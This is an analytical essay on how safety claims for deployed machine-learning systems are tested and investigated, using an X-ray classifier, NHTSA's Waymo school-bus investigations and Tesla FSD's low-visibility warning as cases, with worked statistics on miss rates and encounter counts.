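Patients would be better off without the classifier if the radiologist overlooked more than about 36% of the cases it misses. A radiologist who normally misses 10% could overlook that many, because those cases may also be difficult for people and a negative result may make the radiologist less watchful.

Developers could test the warning by giving radiologists X-rays from the weak slice with and without it. If the warning cut the share they overlooked from a half to a quarter, it would halve the number of missed patients, and the safety argument could include it as a measure with a known effect. If the share stayed at a half, the warning would have no measured benefit, although the manufacturer would still have disclosed the weakness. The study should also run long enough to show whether radiologists stop reading the warning.

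Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FDA removed its discussion of this bias from a guidance document on decision-support software. That document helps determine which software counts as a medical device. Software that analyses medical images still counts as one, so the change doesn't exempt X-ray classifiers from review. But it removes one place where the agency had treated overreliance as a reason for closer regulation.

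Disclosure can be more useful to a hospital than to an individual clinician. A clinician can't tell which negative X-rays contain a subtle fracture, but a hospital can estimate how many such fractures it sees, test the network on its own past cases, and decide whether to buy it or require a second reading. In the collapsed-lung example, the hospital could easily see that its emergency patients have no drains and demand a limit on the miss rate for that group. A regulator could also require this limit before the device goes on sale.

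## Weaknesses found on the road: school buses and poor visibility

US car makers certify their own vehicles and don't need a regulator's approval before they put a driving system on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates when it suspects a defect. Two of its investigations each concern a recognisable condition in which a driving system failed repeatedly. In one, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, passed stopped school buses. In the other, cars using Tesla's driver assistance crashed in sun glare, fog or dust.

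### A fault that arrived with an update

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October because of a media report. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident, but the agency judged that the likelihood of earlier similar incidents was high because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

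Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts the behaviour of other road users. After this change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the system determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

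Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company had corrected all affected cars by 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 driving systems, three weeks after correcting the last car, so the recall required no further work on the cars.

The form doesn't specify whether the prediction method is a neural network. In the behaviour it describes, the car was already stopping or had stopped, so it had presumably recognised the bus. The cars could therefore have scored very well on a test of school bus detection despite the fault.

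### Violations after the correction

The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all its buses. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defect office, emailed Waymo about the district's records. The email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), mentions 19 violations and asks whether Waymo has a software fix and plans a recall. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, five of the violations happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the updates don't work, because some cars did not receive them until 17 November.

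Later violations are harder to explain away. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports 24 violations by mid-January, the latest four on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

The last of these is the best documented. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no enforcement power, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

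This sequence differs from the one in the recall, where the car's own software determined that the car was in the way. Other incidents may differ too. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a car that slowed but did not fully stop on 19 December while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of those came before the August release, the recall cannot explain it.

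Waymo may therefore have fixed only one of several causes of the weakness. Its recall covers cars that start moving again because their software classifies them as being in the way. The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) cover any car that passes a school bus while the stop arm is out. A claim that the weakness is gone has to use the broader definition, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move.

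On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). The total is confidential, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the filing. NHTSA has not found that the correction failed.

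### Testing the repair inside and outside the weak region

Waymo would need new tests with stopped school buses before it could claim that the repair worked. NHTSA's recall report mentions "successful validation" but does not give the number of tests, scenarios or failures.

In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns and conditions. Such data is useful for development, but collecting it is not a pass-or-fail test. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

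Even if the cars had stopped every time in the parking lot, the test might not have reproduced the recalled fault, which appeared only when the software classified the car as blocking someone. A better test would put traffic around the bus and have the car approach from several directions, including from a side street, as in the Atlanta incident. It would also include the remote assistants, because they can overrule a car that has correctly stopped.

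Waymo would also have to look for new failures in other situations. The correction prioritises staying still for a school bus over making way, so an obvious test is an ambulance coming up behind a car that is waiting for a bus. Such tests matter because the feature for making way was older than the August release and, according to Waymo, caused the original fault only after engineers changed the predictions it relied on.

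### Counting the buses that the cars met

We can learn little from the number of violations without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. Austin counted 19 violations up to 20 November and 5 more by mid-January. If the cars met equally many stopped buses in both periods, the drop would be good evidence of an improvement, because without one, the chance of 5 or fewer of the 24 violations falling in the second period would be about 1 in 300. But if the cars met only a third as many stopped buses in the second period as in the first, we would expect 6 of the 24 violations to fall in the second period even without an improvement.

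The second period was shorter and included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays, so one third is a plausible fraction. If Waymo had more cars on the road by then, the fraction would be higher.

The same problem affects NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the correction. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 40 incidents in 50,000 encounters before the correction and 60 in 300,000 afterwards. Most incidents would then have come after it, even though the rate fell from 8 to 2 per 10,000 encounters. The finding therefore shows that the correction did not end the violations, but not whether they became rarer.

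On 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to report the missing figure, which is how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has publicly cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", as quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A limit of 1 violation in 10,000 encounters requires 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten school weeks with unchanged software.

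That would require Waymo to check the cars' recordings of every encounter. Its current public evidence is weaker. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. But a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it, and buses in other cities may have no cameras. Waymo found the first known case of the recalled fault through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays.

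### Waymo's public case for its safety

Waymo defends itself publicly mainly with crash statistics for all its driving. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, the company claims five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. These figures matter for the claim that the cars are safe overall, but they cannot show whether the school bus weakness is repaired, because a Waymo car could pass every stopped bus it met without changing either figure, as long as it hit nobody.

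None of the known violations led to a collision, and Waymo points out that the sensors for detecting people kept working while its cars drove past the buses. These points concern the probability of harm after a failure, which belongs in any estimate of residual risk, but the violations themselves provide little evidence that this probability is low. With no collisions in 24 passes, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass. Children were visible in 7 of the 22 violations recorded by late December, and for those the limit is about 35%. Waymo's wider record with pedestrians is a reason to expect a much lower risk, but most of that record comes from other situations.

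Waymo also says that its cars do better than people around school buses. Its Safety Board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, but NHTSA's recall report doesn't give them. Waymo's 24 can't be fairly compared with the more than 7,000 citations Austin had issued to all vehicles, because human drivers met far more buses. An Austin police official told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of cited drivers did not receive a second citation. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because it sets a whole fleet against individuals. But the cars run the same software, so a fault in one will recur in the others until engineers correct it.

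Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* counts two failed fixes and asks how outsiders can be confident the next time a company says a problem is fixed. The Austin school district had proposed that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This restriction didn't depend on a fix, and it would have been easy to enforce because it was based only on the time of day. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

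Waymo accepted a restriction in a later case. In July 2026, it filed a recall because its cars could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

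### Tesla's warning about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras, and glare, fog and dust can blind them. Tesla added a function called degradation detection, which is meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In a safety argument, this function is a runtime monitor and the driver provides the safe reaction. The claim would be that a loss of camera visibility in fog is acceptable because the driver will be warned in time.

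NHTSA began to examine this claim in October 2024, after four reported crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last step before it closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla updated the degradation detection after the pedestrian's death, but the update would have affected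 only three of the nine crashes.

The record doesn't show how often the warning fails, because NHTSA started from crashes, and a driver who takes over after a timely warning usually leaves no crash report. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

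The public record does not show which component failed. The cameras may have recorded too little, the network may have missed a vehicle visible in the image, or the monitor's threshold may have been too high. Jalopnik blames Tesla's decision to stop using radar. This is a reasonable suspicion because fog affects radar much less than cameras, but nobody has shown that radar would have prevented these nine crashes.

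On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. One is for all material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us", according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek.

### Testing a monitor where the network fails

A monitor for poor visibility can pass a test on foggy roads and still be of little use. Suppose Tesla tested one on 10,000 minutes of driving in fog or glare, and the network lost track of the vehicle ahead in 100 of them. If the monitor gave a timely warning in 8,910 of the other 9,900 minutes, but in only 30 of the 100 in which the network failed, it would have detected poor visibility 89% of the time while missing 70% of the dangerous cases.

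This pattern is plausible if the monitor uses the same pictures as the network, since a thin haze might hide a distant grey lorry from both. The drivers in this example would also receive about 300 warnings for every one that came before a real failure, and many drivers would learn to ignore them. A more sensitive monitor would catch more failures but make the problem of ignored warnings worse.

Developers therefore need a collection of cases in which the network lost a vehicle, including the many that ended harmlessly. They cannot build it from camera images alone, because they cannot count missed vehicles that the images do not show. Test cars could carry radar or laser sensors to detect these vehicles, even if the cars on sale do not. Developers could then measure how many of the misses the monitor predicted and how early.

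Fog and glare are probably common in a large fleet's recordings, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar images could miss these moments, just as it could miss half-hidden pedestrians.

The warning also has to come early. A car at 110 km/h covers about 76 metres while a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, and needs another 67 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver can see only 100 metres ahead, a warning that comes when a stationary vehicle appears is too late to avoid a collision. The monitor has to respond to the fog before a vehicle is visible. A test that counts any warning before impact as a success would therefore be misleading.

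Finally, the developers would have to test how drivers respond to warnings. In 2024, Tesla changed its degradation warning from red to yellow and removed the sound. NHTSA's July requests also cover this change. Even if the software detected every patch of fog, a less noticeable warning could leave more drivers reacting too late.

### Investigation after deployment

Where a system needs approval before sale, the developer has to show an assessor that it is safe enough. In a defect investigation, the system is already in use and the regulator has to establish that something is wrong with it. The Waymo evaluation began with one news report about a fleet that had driven 100 million miles.

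NHTSA then asked Waymo for each car's ODD, the tests and the criteria used to judge them, every relevant design change since March 2020, and the rules for remote assistants. Much of this would belong in a safety argument written beforehand. A company that fails to answer risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million. But the request covers only school buses, so closing such an investigation would not certify the rest of the driving system or mean that anyone had searched for other weaknesses.

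Investigators have evidence that an assessor lacks before deployment, because the failures happened on real streets, including in conditions that the developers may not have thought to test. The public sees only part of this evidence. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the Tesla investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

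In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, but this doesn't guarantee openness either. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch file on Tesla's system is sealed, so an outside researcher cannot check whether the Dutch authority tested the visibility warning on the inputs where the cameras fail.
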